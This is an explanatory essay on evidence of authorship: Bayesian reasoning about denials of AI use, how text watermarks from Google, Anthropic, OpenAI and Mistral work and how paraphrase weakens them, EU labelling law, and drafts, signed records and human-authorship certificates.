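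Witnesses can quickly overcome general doubts about forgery. Suppose the reader gives the councillor's message a 60% chance of being genuine, and a recipient would confirm a genuine message 90% of the time and a forged one 10% of the time. Each confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and two independent confirmations raise the chance to 99%. The confirmations would add much less if the recipients were political allies who had agreed on a story. A denial therefore helps the councillor most when there is only one recipient, who has lost the phone or has a reason to lie.

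### "The AI wrote it, so I did not mean it"

A sender may instead admit to sending the words but blame the machine that drafted them. This excuse has some merit, because a polished draft can state a view more strongly than the sender would have. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) concerns this gap between what people think and what readers infer from the text.

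Air Canada has already tried a version of the argument. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after their flight. When the passenger took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it said it was not liable for what the chatbot had written. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this, held the company responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. A person who reads a machine-written draft before sending it has an even weaker excuse, because nobody at the airline had read the chatbot's answer before the passenger did.

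Blaming AI may not help much in private life either. Khadpe and colleagues found no clear sign that disclosing AI help makes readers judge the sender of an unkind message less harshly. A sender who blames AI also admits to taking little care over the message.

### "I wrote it myself"

Some people who used AI say they did all the writing themselves. Most of the disputes over novels and prizes remain open because nobody has shown whether the author's denial is true. Keeping quiet about using AI is more common than lying about it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) describes rising use of AI without disclosure, but a campaign that doesn't mention AI has not claimed that a person wrote every word.

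A 2025 High Court case in London came closer to a settled answer. A barrister had cited five cases that did not exist, and denied in a witness statement that AI was responsible. The judges thought that either the barrister had deliberately included fake cases, or AI had produced them and the denial was untrue. They considered that either could be contempt of court, but left the matter to the profession's regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings. Anyone could look up the cases and find that they were missing, so the judges did not need an AI detector.

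A denial of AI use is stronger evidence of innocence when guilty people often confess. John Grady, the Ohio teacher who questions pupils about flagged essays, estimates that three quarters of those who used AI admit it. If that is right and honest pupils never confess, an innocent pupil is four times as likely to deny it as a guilty one. If flags are right 60% of the time, a denial then lowers the chance that a flagged pupil used AI from 60% to 27%. But Grady cannot count the pupils who lied successfully, so the true share of confessions is probably lower. Novelists with a large contract at stake have much more reason to keep denying AI use than pupils who can rewrite an essay for less credit, so their denials are weaker evidence.

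### Whether warnings make it worse

If Chesney and Citron are right, general warnings about fakes should make genuine texts easier to disown. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, run in November 2023 with 897 Canadian adults. Some watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Others watched a video about making art with the same tools, or no video. All of them then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated fakes, had happened.

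People who had seen the disinformation video called more items fake than those who had seen no video, with an odds ratio of 1.16. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise call half the items fake would call about 54% of them fake. They were more suspicious of genuine and fake items alike, and no better at telling them apart.

Even a small rise in suspicion can do more harm than good when most items are genuine. If 50 of 1,000 items are fake and a warning makes people reject an extra 4% of both fake and genuine items, they catch 2 more fakes and wrongly reject 38 more genuine items. Zhu and Molnar found something similar with personal messages. People thought less of an email's sender when reminded that a chatbot might have written it.

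Other results are less worrying. In Tulin's experiment, a separate measure of participants' overall tendency to answer "fake" did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who already knew about generative AI were also less likely than others to call items fake, although they may have differed in other ways, such as education. The experiment did not include a denial, so it shows that a warning can increase doubt, but not that the doubt would help a liar.

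Schiff and colleagues' studies provide only weak evidence about that. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the benefit of each denial in the text condition rose slightly. But the researchers recruited the two groups through different websites, and the second study came just after an election, when people may have been more partisan.

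Fact-checks of particular claims may avoid the problem, because people learn from them which item to doubt. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check that rejected the politician's false denial removed the gain in support. But the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations, so this was not a hard test. Outside an experiment, a fact-check may also arrive days after the denial and reach fewer people.

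## Watermarks in the words themselves

Detectors such as Pangram look for habits of machine writing, which a careful person may share. The company that runs a language model can instead leave a pattern, called a watermark, in the model's word choices and keep the secret key needed to find it. The watermark adds no label or hidden characters, so a marked letter looks like any other.

Several of the main chatbots began marking their text in 2026 because European law now requires it. What a mark can show about a letter depends on how the chatbot puts the mark into the words.

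### How a model picks each word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that breaks off after "and". The model would almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" both fit, so the software uses a random number to choose between them. A letter takes hundreds of these draws, so one request can produce a huge number of different letters that are about equally good.

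With a watermark, the software calculates the random numbers from the secret key and the last few tokens. They look random to anyone without the key, but the provider can recalculate them later from the text and the key, without the user's prompt. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French company Mistral's paper on its own watermark, compares this to producing heads and tails with a secret formula. Anyone who knows the formula can reproduce the sequence, whereas a real coin would match 12 flips of it only about once in 4,096 tries.

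### Counting green words

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the simplest scheme in 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before drawing each token, the software uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the tokens, γ, such as half. The software adds a bonus to the score of every green token and then draws as usual.

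If "overcast" and "grey" each start with a 50% chance and only "grey" is green, a bonus of 2 multiplies the weight of "grey" by e², about 7.4, and raises its chance to 88%. After a different word, "grey" may be on the red list, so the scheme does not favour the same words throughout a text.

To test a text, the provider rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. In a text of *T* tokens, a writer who knows nothing about the key will use about γ*T* green ones. The test measures how far the actual number, *G*, exceeds this:

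z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count expected by chance. With 130 green tokens out of 200 and γ = 0.5, the count is 30 above the expected 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

A watermark is much easier to detect in a longer text. If 65% of the tokens are green regardless of length, z equals 0.3√*T* for a text of *T* tokens. A 50-token apology then has a z of only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would exceed, while an 800-token letter has a z of 8.5.

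This test has a big advantage over the detectors described earlier because its green lists have nothing to do with style. Someone with a small English vocabulary hits them no more often than a novelist does, so developers can calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from samples of human writing that may leave some groups out. However, a person who quotes marked text will copy its pattern. Someone who keeps repeating a phrase may also repeat a chance match, so the software should count each repeated phrase only once. The test also doesn't depend on machine prose remaining different from human prose, since the provider creates the difference on purpose.

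### A tournament between candidates

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can watermark text without favouring some words over others on average. It replaces the single draw that picks each word with a small tournament among candidate words (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

In the smallest version, the software draws two candidate words using the model's own probabilities, and both may be the same word. The key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The software picks the candidate with the higher value, or chooses at random if they tie. If the model gives "grey" and "overcast" equal chances, the results are as follows.

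| Values from the key | Chance of "grey" |
|---|---|
| "grey" 1, "overcast" 0 | 75% |
| "grey" 0, "overcast" 1 | 25% |
| Both 0 or both 1 | 50% |

"Grey" is as likely to get the higher value as the lower one, so over many contexts its chance of being chosen is still 50%. A larger tournament might start with eight candidates and play three rounds, using new values in each round. To test a text, the provider recalculates the values of all its tokens and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

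The idea goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked out a similar scheme at OpenAI in 2022. The key gives each token a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token. Each token is chosen with probability exactly *p*. But the key and the preceding words determine the next word, so people who make the same request may keep getting the same answer.

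OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, limits this loss of variety. Xiang Li, first author on its technical report, explained the principle to 科学网, a Chinese science news site, using the example of a model that gives "warm" and "cold" equal chances. Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across all keys is still 50%, and the choice remains partly random with any one key. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is, falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the watermark uses up 12% of the entropy in that choice. The provider sets a limit on how much textGrain may use.

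### Whether the prose gets worse

Many people assume a watermark must make writing worse. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favours it. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, also doubted that word choices could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning.

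The objection is right about green lists. If a model gives a red word a 70% chance and a green word a 30% chance, a bonus of 2 raises the green word's chance to 76%. The objection doesn't apply to the tournament, which on average leaves the chances at 70% and 30%. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, replies that there was never an original text for the watermark to spoil, because the software would have picked one of many possible texts at random anyway.

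Tests support this reply. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked answers from Google's Gemini and found no significant difference. People who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. OpenAI found no meaningful drop in its Astra model's benchmark scores. The companies ran these tests themselves, but anyone can check the mathematics behind the result. Writers who care about every word still have a good reason to choose their own, as they did before watermarks.

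### Why short and exact text carries little signal

A watermark can only work where the model has a choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia", and the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Both candidates in the tournament will almost certainly be "Mathematica", so that word is chosen regardless of its value.

For the two-candidate tournament, the effect is easy to calculate. If *c* is the chance that both candidates are the same word, the average value of the winner is

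1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4.

With two equally likely words, *c* is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. When one word has a 99.9% probability, *c* is about 0.998 and the average is 0.5005, almost the same as in unmarked text. If *c* is 0.9 throughout a document, the average is 0.525. The provider then needs about 5,000 tokens to get evidence as strong as 200 tokens would give if every choice were between two equally likely words, because the signal is a fifth as large and the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the signal.

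*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, states that detection works if some stretch of the text contains enough entropy. Readers of personal messages therefore can't always rely on watermarks. A condolence note has little entropy because it is short and much of it consists of set phrases such as "sorry for your loss", in which the first word or two largely determine the rest. A long, chatty letter is much easier to mark because it could take many possible turns.

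### What European law requires

Providers had little reason to watermark text voluntarily. Aaronson says OpenAI's leadership decided against the 2022 scheme mainly because customers might dislike the watermark and move to a competitor without one. He hoped California would solve this by requiring everyone to watermark, but the state's law covers images, video and audio, not text. According to CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp*, the United States has no federal requirement, while China's rules go further than Europe's.

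Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. A regulation called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the rule as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

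The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in June. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the Act. About 190 organisations had signed it by July, according to Anthropic.

For most files, the code calls for two layers of marking, usually a watermark and signed information attached to the file. Free-form text needs only the watermark because attached information is lost when the words are copied. According to the law firm Freshfields, the duty covers only text of more than 200 tokens. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* reports that the code acknowledges text watermarks may be less reliable.

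The threshold makes technical sense because the tests work poorly on short passages. It would require a mark on the 230-word emails in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, but it would exempt many of the messages in which effort matters most, such as a text apologising for a cancelled dinner.

### Who marks text, and who can check it

By December 2026 three of the largest providers were marking text, or had started to, but each drew the boundaries differently.

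| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text | Few outsiders |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere only if business customers switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. It chose to mark text everywhere because it had no lasting way to restrict marks to one region. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it started with models launched on or after 2 August and has since added older ones. Six of those older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

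OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October. OpenAI says in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that text watermarking still has "significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT's watermark was to reach EU users over the following weeks, and that customers who build products on OpenAI's models can turn it on in any country. For those customers, it is off by default. A letter written with ChatGPT in Chicago will therefore normally carry no watermark, even if the recipient lives in Paris.

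### How well the marks survive

OpenAI set its test to a false-positive rate of 1% and measured how many watermarked passages the test found. In unedited writing about psychology, it detected about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. The rate for mathematics was substantially lower, as one would expect where the wording is less free. 科学网 gives the results for 400-token passages after some of the words have been replaced with synonyms.

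| Words replaced | Marked passages found |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The detection rate falls so quickly partly because each random number depends on the preceding tokens as well as the key. In an imagined watermark that uses the last four tokens, changing one token spoils the test at that position and the next four. About 59% of positions remain intact when a tenth of the tokens change at random (0.9⁵), and only 24% when a quarter change. The length needed for equally strong evidence is inversely proportional to the square of the intact share, so a text with 24% of its positions intact would have to be about 18 times as long as an unedited one.

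Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out the limits for very long texts. Let ε be the share of positions where the watermark survives, and Δ the chance that the model picks something other than its favourite token. With the basic version of textGrain, the length needed for reliable detection grows roughly as

1 / (ε²Δ²),

compared with 1 / (ε²Δ) for Aaronson's scheme. If only half as many positions survive, both need four times as much text. But if the wording becomes ten times more predictable, Aaronson's scheme needs about ten times as much text and textGrain about a hundred times as much. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace this weakness to the way OpenAI built textGrain. They constructed a simple alternative that preserves just as much randomness and is easier to detect, so a future version might avoid the problem.

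OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text. Two months later, Mistral reported that its method found 91–95% of marked 256-token passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ahead of both textGrain and SynthID-Text. Each company tested its own product and chose the conditions, so these results don't settle which is best. Mistral's figures do suggest that a few hundred tokens of unedited text can be enough for a much stricter test than the one OpenAI reported.

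### What a mark shows

A test that finds 80% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones has a likelihood ratio of 80. That is strong evidence, but a teacher with 1,000 essays, 10 of them from a marked model, would get about 8 correct flags and 10 false ones. The best commercial detectors currently do better than that. The provider can make the test stricter, but it will then miss more marked text, though only slightly more in long documents. OpenAI had listed the number of false positives as a drawback of text watermarks some years earlier, in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*.

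A correct positive result shows that one provider's model probably chose many of the words. Like a correct flag from a detector, it does not show who had the ideas. Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited, and Li says a mark cannot reveal how much of a text is AI-written.

Translation is the clearest case. The accountant from the earlier examples might write her application in her first language, explaining in her own way how customs duty works, and have Claude translate it. Claude chooses every English word, so her letter is watermarked as strongly as one that another applicant generated from a one-line prompt. An employer who rejected watermarked letters would reject both applicants, even though the accountant worked out what to say herself.

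Light proofreading is unlikely to leave a detectable mark. If a model chooses 10 of the 200 tokens in a letter, and 65% of those come out green instead of 50%, the expected number of green tokens rises from 100 to 101.5. No test could separate that from chance. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that companies using Claude to clean up, translate or format their press releases could stamp them with an AI signature. The worry is justified for translations and for drafts that Claude largely rewords, but not for a few corrected commas. Waters' *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that some Claude users had similar concerns, and that Anthropic replied that a mark shows Claude processed the text, not necessarily that Claude wrote it.

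That distinction may not protect the writer. Readers who learn that a text is watermarked may apply the disclosure penalty described earlier, as they would with any other AI label, even if the writer used the model only to translate.

### What a missing mark shows

If the test finds nothing, the reader learns much less. The text may be too short, the sender may have edited it heavily, or the sender may have used a model that leaves no mark. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers its developer has published) and run it with ordinary random draws.

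Suppose that 40 of 100 letters are machine written, half of them by a model whose watermark the reader can test for. If the test detects 80% of those, it identifies 16 letters. Of the remaining 84, 24 are machine written, so the chance that any one of them is machine written has fallen only from 40% to 29%. If the senders had changed enough words to cut detection to 17%, the chance would have fallen only to 38%. "No watermark found" would then be almost no evidence of human authorship, and a reader who took it as proof would be worse off than one who had never run the test.

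Checking for more providers' watermarks would help, but each provider has its own key, so the reader would need a separate test for each. Five independent tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would together wrongly flag nearly 5% of human-written texts unless each provider made its test stricter.

OpenAI's public tool for checking images gives no firm conclusion when it finds no mark, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). This caution is even more important for text, because rewording a paragraph is easy and can remove the mark.

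### Readers without a key

The widow who wonders about her customer's condolence note cannot run any of these tests. Anthropic's preview is open to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil-society groups, and to some companies that must check their own output. A university might get access, but a friend or a small employer would not. OpenAI restricts access more tightly. Aaronson says university colleagues had been begging for a way to check students' work, and that Google's limits on testing made its watermark of little use to them.

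Bray (2026), in *Text Watermarking*, points out that the provider holds the secret and can refuse a check to anyone who it considers unentitled or who hasn't paid enough. Ball calls the European approach "Machine-Only Transparency", because a company can fully obey the law while the person who receives the text learns nothing. The criticism is fair for private letters, such as an apology, which nobody has to label. The Act separately requires visible labels on some published material about matters of public interest.

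Providers have reasons to be cautious about offering a public test. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, and past false accusations in schools show how much harm such a test could do. It would also let people check whether their edits had removed a watermark. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that anyone can check without learning a secret, but the main providers have not adopted one for text.

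Researchers can benefit even from an imperfect test, because they don't have to decide about any single writer. If a test finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then

share of marked texts = (share flagged − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01).

If the watermark detector flags 9% of a large collection of application letters, about 10% carried a watermark. This would give economists a better measure of how many applicants use a particular model, if they allow for editing. It still would not help an employer judge what any one letter shows about its sender.

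### Privacy, removal and forgery

Some people fear that a watermark could identify the user. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing about the person, the organisation or the conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Replying to readers of his post, Aaronson accepted that a watermark could carry a little extra information, such as which model produced the text or when. Distinguishing a billion users would take about 30 bits. A short message has little room for them, but a long document might have enough, so users have to trust the provider's promise. A recipient who checks a private letter through a provider's service also has to show the company the letter.

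People who want to hide their use of AI can usually remove a watermark with some extra work. Anthropic expects part of it to survive light edits, while replacing every word removes it completely. Aaronson describes research on watermarks in the meaning of a text instead of its exact words, which should be harder to remove. But he cites a theoretical result by Boaz Barak and colleagues that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can withstand every attempt to remove it. Watermarks will therefore mostly catch people who don't know about them or think they have nothing to hide.

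Having to remove a watermark means that passing off machine text as one's own takes a little effort again. But that effort doesn't help an employer judge ability, because rewording a finished letter takes far less knowledge than writing a good one, so able and less able applicants can both do it easily. It might be slightly better evidence of care, except that the person making the effort is trying to deceive the reader.

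Forgery can also work in the other direction. Since a model leaves its mark on text it rewrites or translates, someone could use one to put a real watermark on another person's ideas and then accuse that person of using AI. The councillor from the previous section might also cite the watermark on a leaked message as a sign of forgery, even though the councillor really sent the message and a chatbot had helped draft it. A watermark identifies the model that chose the words but doesn't show who sent them.

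## Drafts, signed records and certificates of human authorship

A reader who finds no watermark in a letter learns very little, so watermarks don't help a writer who worked unaided and wants credit for it. Such writers have begun to offer their own evidence, and several companies and organisations now help them produce it. The table compares four kinds of this evidence.

| Scheme | What it records | Who vouches for it | What a reader can check | Claim it supports |
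|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process record | Drafts, edits or keystrokes | The writer, sometimes with a software company's time stamps | How the text changed over time | Somebody typed or revised the text during that period |
| Signed provenance data | Where a file came from and what software did to it | Usually the software's maker or a publisher | Whether the signature is valid and the file unchanged | The file came from that source |
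| Certificate of human authorship | A signed promise | The author | Whether the work is on a public register | The author accepts liability if the promise is false |
| Personhood credential | The result of an identity check | Whoever made the check | Whether the credential is valid | A real person controls the account |

An edit history, a signed file, a certificate and a valid credential all fail to prove that a person composed the text. A novelist can read a chatbot's chapter on one screen and type it into a document on another, and she would then have all four.

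### Drafts, edit histories and keystrokes

In *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, Illingworth (2026) advises writers to build an "audit trail" while they work. It includes the version history that Google Docs and Word can save automatically, dated copies of early drafts, photographs of notebook pages and voice memos. Illingworth also advises writers who use AI to log each session, noting what they asked for and which suggestions they accepted or refused. The log gives an editor far more detail than the words "written with AI", but its reliability depends on the writer, who makes the entries.

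Newer tools collect such evidence automatically. 凤凰网, relaying WIRED, names Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Depending on the tool, they record typing, save edit histories or register a time-stamped fingerprint of the text. The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing one comma produces a different hash, so a company that stored the hash in March can later confirm that this exact text existed then, without having kept a copy. ObraVera's developer accepts that the tool can show who registered a text and when, but not whether AI wrote it. Spero, of Pangram, points out that a cheat can retype a machine's text word for word or have a program type it.

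Typing rhythm might expose a copyist, because people tend to slow down at difficult passages when composing and type more evenly when copying. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) reports a correlation between the complexity of a passage and the gaps between keystrokes of 0.35 to 0.55 for genuine composition and below 0.15 for copying. Condrey also tested a simple classifier using seven features of typing on data from 4,971 writers. Given a random composer and a random copyist, it would rate the composer as more likely to be composing 83% of the time.

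That is useful but modest evidence. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that makes the two kinds of error equally common classifies about 75% of each group correctly, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. A university that set the threshold to wrongly suspect only 1% of honest writers would catch about 16% of the copyists. A typing program could also add pauses in plausible places. Condrey's company, Writerslogic, makes a tool of this kind.

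### Whether drafts prove anything

Friedman argued in November 2026 that drafts and notes prove little or nothing about AI use. She was writing about Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose eleven drafts had not reassured her agent. A writer can give a chatbot all her notes and half-finished chapters, then ask it to repair a plot hole, improve the ending and fix the pacing, though Friedman says many people imagine that a writer who uses AI just types in a prompt and receives a novel. Good notes make the chatbot more useful, so a writer with a thick folder of drafts may have relied on AI heavily. Friedman therefore sees no point in writers making a special effort to create a paper trail.

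How much drafts prove depends on what the author is accused of. Suppose an editor with a flagged manuscript thinks there is a 40% chance that the author worked unaided, a 30% chance that AI generated the whole book, and a 30% chance that the author drafted it and AI then rewrote much of it. Suppose also that 90% of unaided authors and 90% of those who had AI rewrite their work could produce a convincing set of drafts, but only 10% of those who generated everything could. The table shows how likely the editor should consider each possibility once the author has produced convincing drafts.

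| What happened | Before seeing drafts | After seeing drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The author worked unaided | 40% | 55% |
| AI generated the whole book | 30% | 5% |
| AI rewrote the author's draft | 30% | 41% |

The drafts nearly rule out that the author generated the book from a prompt, with a likelihood ratio of 9. They don't help distinguish unaided authors from those who had AI rewrite their work, and the probability of a rewrite rises because generation from a prompt is now less likely. Friedman's "little to nothing" is right about AI rewriting, which is probably the case that worries publishers most, but it is too strong as a general rule.

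The best reply to her is Illingworth's point that nobody can produce three weeks of edits after an accusation arrives. This is true only if someone other than the writer controls the dates, because a chatbot can turn a finished novel into a set of rough "early drafts" in an afternoon. If an outside company dates each version as the writer saves it, a forger has to start before anybody has complained. A full edit history, unlike a folder of drafts, can also show whether a new paragraph was added a few words at a time or all at once.

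To fake an edit history, a forger has to retype the text. At 40 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes about 38 hours. Forging a history therefore takes much longer than forging a text, though 38 hours is little work for a large advance. The history's value to an editor depends on how many dishonest writers would fake one. If 90% of honest writers have a complete history and 30% of dishonest ones have faked one, a history has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 50% chance that the writer is honest to 75%. If typing programs led 80% of dishonest writers to fake one, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 and the chance would be only 53%. A 150-word condolence note takes less than four minutes to retype, so its edit history would prove almost nothing about who wrote it.

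Records can also harm the writer, as the early versions of Orélien's novel apparently did. Friedman takes this as another reason not to bother keeping them. But a writer with something to hide risks more by giving a publisher every draft to search, so offering the drafts is some evidence of honesty even before anyone reads them.

### Signed data and copied text

Software can attach a signed record to a file. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), calls this record a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that a program collects statements about the file, such as what made it, and adds a digital signature on behalf of the person or company vouching for them. The manifest also contains a hash of the content, so a reader's software can tell whether the file has changed since the signing.

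Signed records can be easy to check. Anthropic's tool for recognising them in files made with Claude is free and public, unlike the company's watermark test. But converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the record.

Plain text has nowhere to store a signed record. When someone copies a paragraph from a signed document into an email, normally only the characters are copied. The C2PA standard gets around this by storing the record in invisible characters. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes the method for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use. Unicode includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which are normally used to choose between versions of a visible character. Since a byte also has 256 possible values, a program can write each byte of the record as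 one invisible character, and the user copies these characters along with the words. A 5,000-byte record would add 5,000 invisible characters, however short the text.

Constable and Hadley object that this breaks Unicode's rules for using these characters. The committee has generally opposed carrying such information in invisible characters, which can interfere with searching and displaying text. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to do so. According to the docs.rs documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements the method, the standard reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible. C2PA also allows the record to be kept in a separate online store, but then the recipient's software has to find it there.

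The invisible record is also fragile. Retyping the letter removes it, as does any program that strips out unusual characters. If the sender corrects a comma after signing, the hash no longer matches and the record becomes invalid. An invalid record could do more damage than no record. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reports an experiment in which people trusted even authentic news images and videos less when the record was incomplete or invalid. They seemed to confuse a fault in the record with a fault in the content.

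An employer could use an intact record to confirm that an application came from a particular program and that nobody has altered it since. Such a record would be good evidence against forgery, and could help settle whether the councillor in the earlier example sent a message. But the program cannot detect whether the applicant came up with the words or copied them from another screen.

### A signed promise

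The Authors Guild lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on a book if they sign an agreement that people wrote its text. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, AI may correct spelling and grammar word by word, but may not rewrite whole sentences. Authors may also use it for very general brainstorming, but having it develop characters or plot goes against the spirit of the mark, even if none of its words end up in the book. Every co-author must sign, and each title gets a number that readers can look up in a public database. The mark is available only for books, not for letters or essays.

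The Guild launched the mark for its members in January 2025 and later opened it to non-members for $10 a title. Lit Hub reports that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by then.

The Guild doesn't check the text for AI because it knows of no truly reliable test. Friedman objected that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises, and that few authors would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars in damages to get a mark dishonestly.

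Rasenberger has a good point in theory. An honest author pays at most $10, while a liar also risks a lawsuit, so the promise is more credible than one with no penalty for lying. Suppose the mark brings an author an extra $2,000 and exposure would cost $200,000. Lying is then profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below 1%. But a lie is hard to prove. Without a test it trusts, the Guild has to rely on monitoring and readers' reports, and a careful liar may well think the chance is below 1%.

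Friedman worries less about swindlers than about established authors who persuade themselves that their use of AI doesn't count. She suspects, from conversations with small presses that run Pangram, that between a quarter and a half of works, particularly non-fiction, contain some AI text. An author may also sign in good faith without knowing what a hired editor did, as Mia Ballard says happened with *Shy Girl*.

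Other schemes don't rely only on the author's promise. Friedman describes Verify My Writing, which sells a "certified human written" seal to authors whose text receives a human score of at least 95 out of 100 from the detector Pangram. The seal adds no evidence beyond that score and has the same weakness with text that is partly machine written. Publishers Weekly (2025) profiled a company that rejected detectors as too easy to fool and hopes to create a market for "organic literature", modelled on organic food.

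### Proof that a person holds the account

The Guild also checks the identity of everyone who registers a book. This lets it know whom to sue and limit how many titles one person can certify in a year.

Proof-of-personhood credentials apply a similar idea to online accounts. An issuer, which could be a government or a company, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them a digital key. When the holder opens an account on a website, the key proves that a person is behind it, in the better designs without revealing who. One swindler could then no longer pose as many different people.

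Verifying that a sender is a real person doesn't show whether that person composed the letter, which is usually what matters to the recipient. The widow accepted that her customer was a real person but doubted that he had composed the note. A verified person can paste in a chatbot's words as easily as anyone else.

### Whether labels change readers' minds

Friedman says no study has shown that certified books are worth more in the market. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell readers whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

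In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both written by Claude. Some saw a human author's name, some saw that an AI had written the story, and some saw no author. The table shows their average rating of the story on a seven-point scale and how long they thought it had taken to write.

| Label | Rating | Estimated writing time |
|---|---|---|
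| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| No author | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| AI author | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The ratings did not differ reliably, although the experiment was too small to detect a slight preference. Estimates of effort differed greatly between the AI label and the other two, but the difference between the human label and no label, which a certificate would rely on, could have been chance. Zhu and Molnar likewise found that assuring people of a human author hardly improved their opinion of an email's sender. A certificate adds little when readers already assume that a person wrote the text.

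Certificates may matter more when people are choosing what to buy. In *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books*, Manewitsch and Kalb showed American book buyers an online shop page for an invented book in their favourite genre. Among the 1,101 people in the final analysis, those whose page named a human author said they would pay $19.76 on average, compared with $14.13 for those whose page named an AI. The researchers measured nine perceptions, and the two groups differed most in how much effort they thought had gone into the book.

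Those prices were hypothetical, but Abel and Johnson (2025) used real money in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They had 654 people read half of a story by GPT-4, telling some that a well-known author had written it and others that ChatGPT had. People who were told it was by ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. But they offered about as much of their 50-cent bonus, and about as many minutes of dull typing work, to read the ending. This was true even of the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing. These readers had already read half the story, however, and Abel and Johnson acknowledge that a label might still affect whether people start one.

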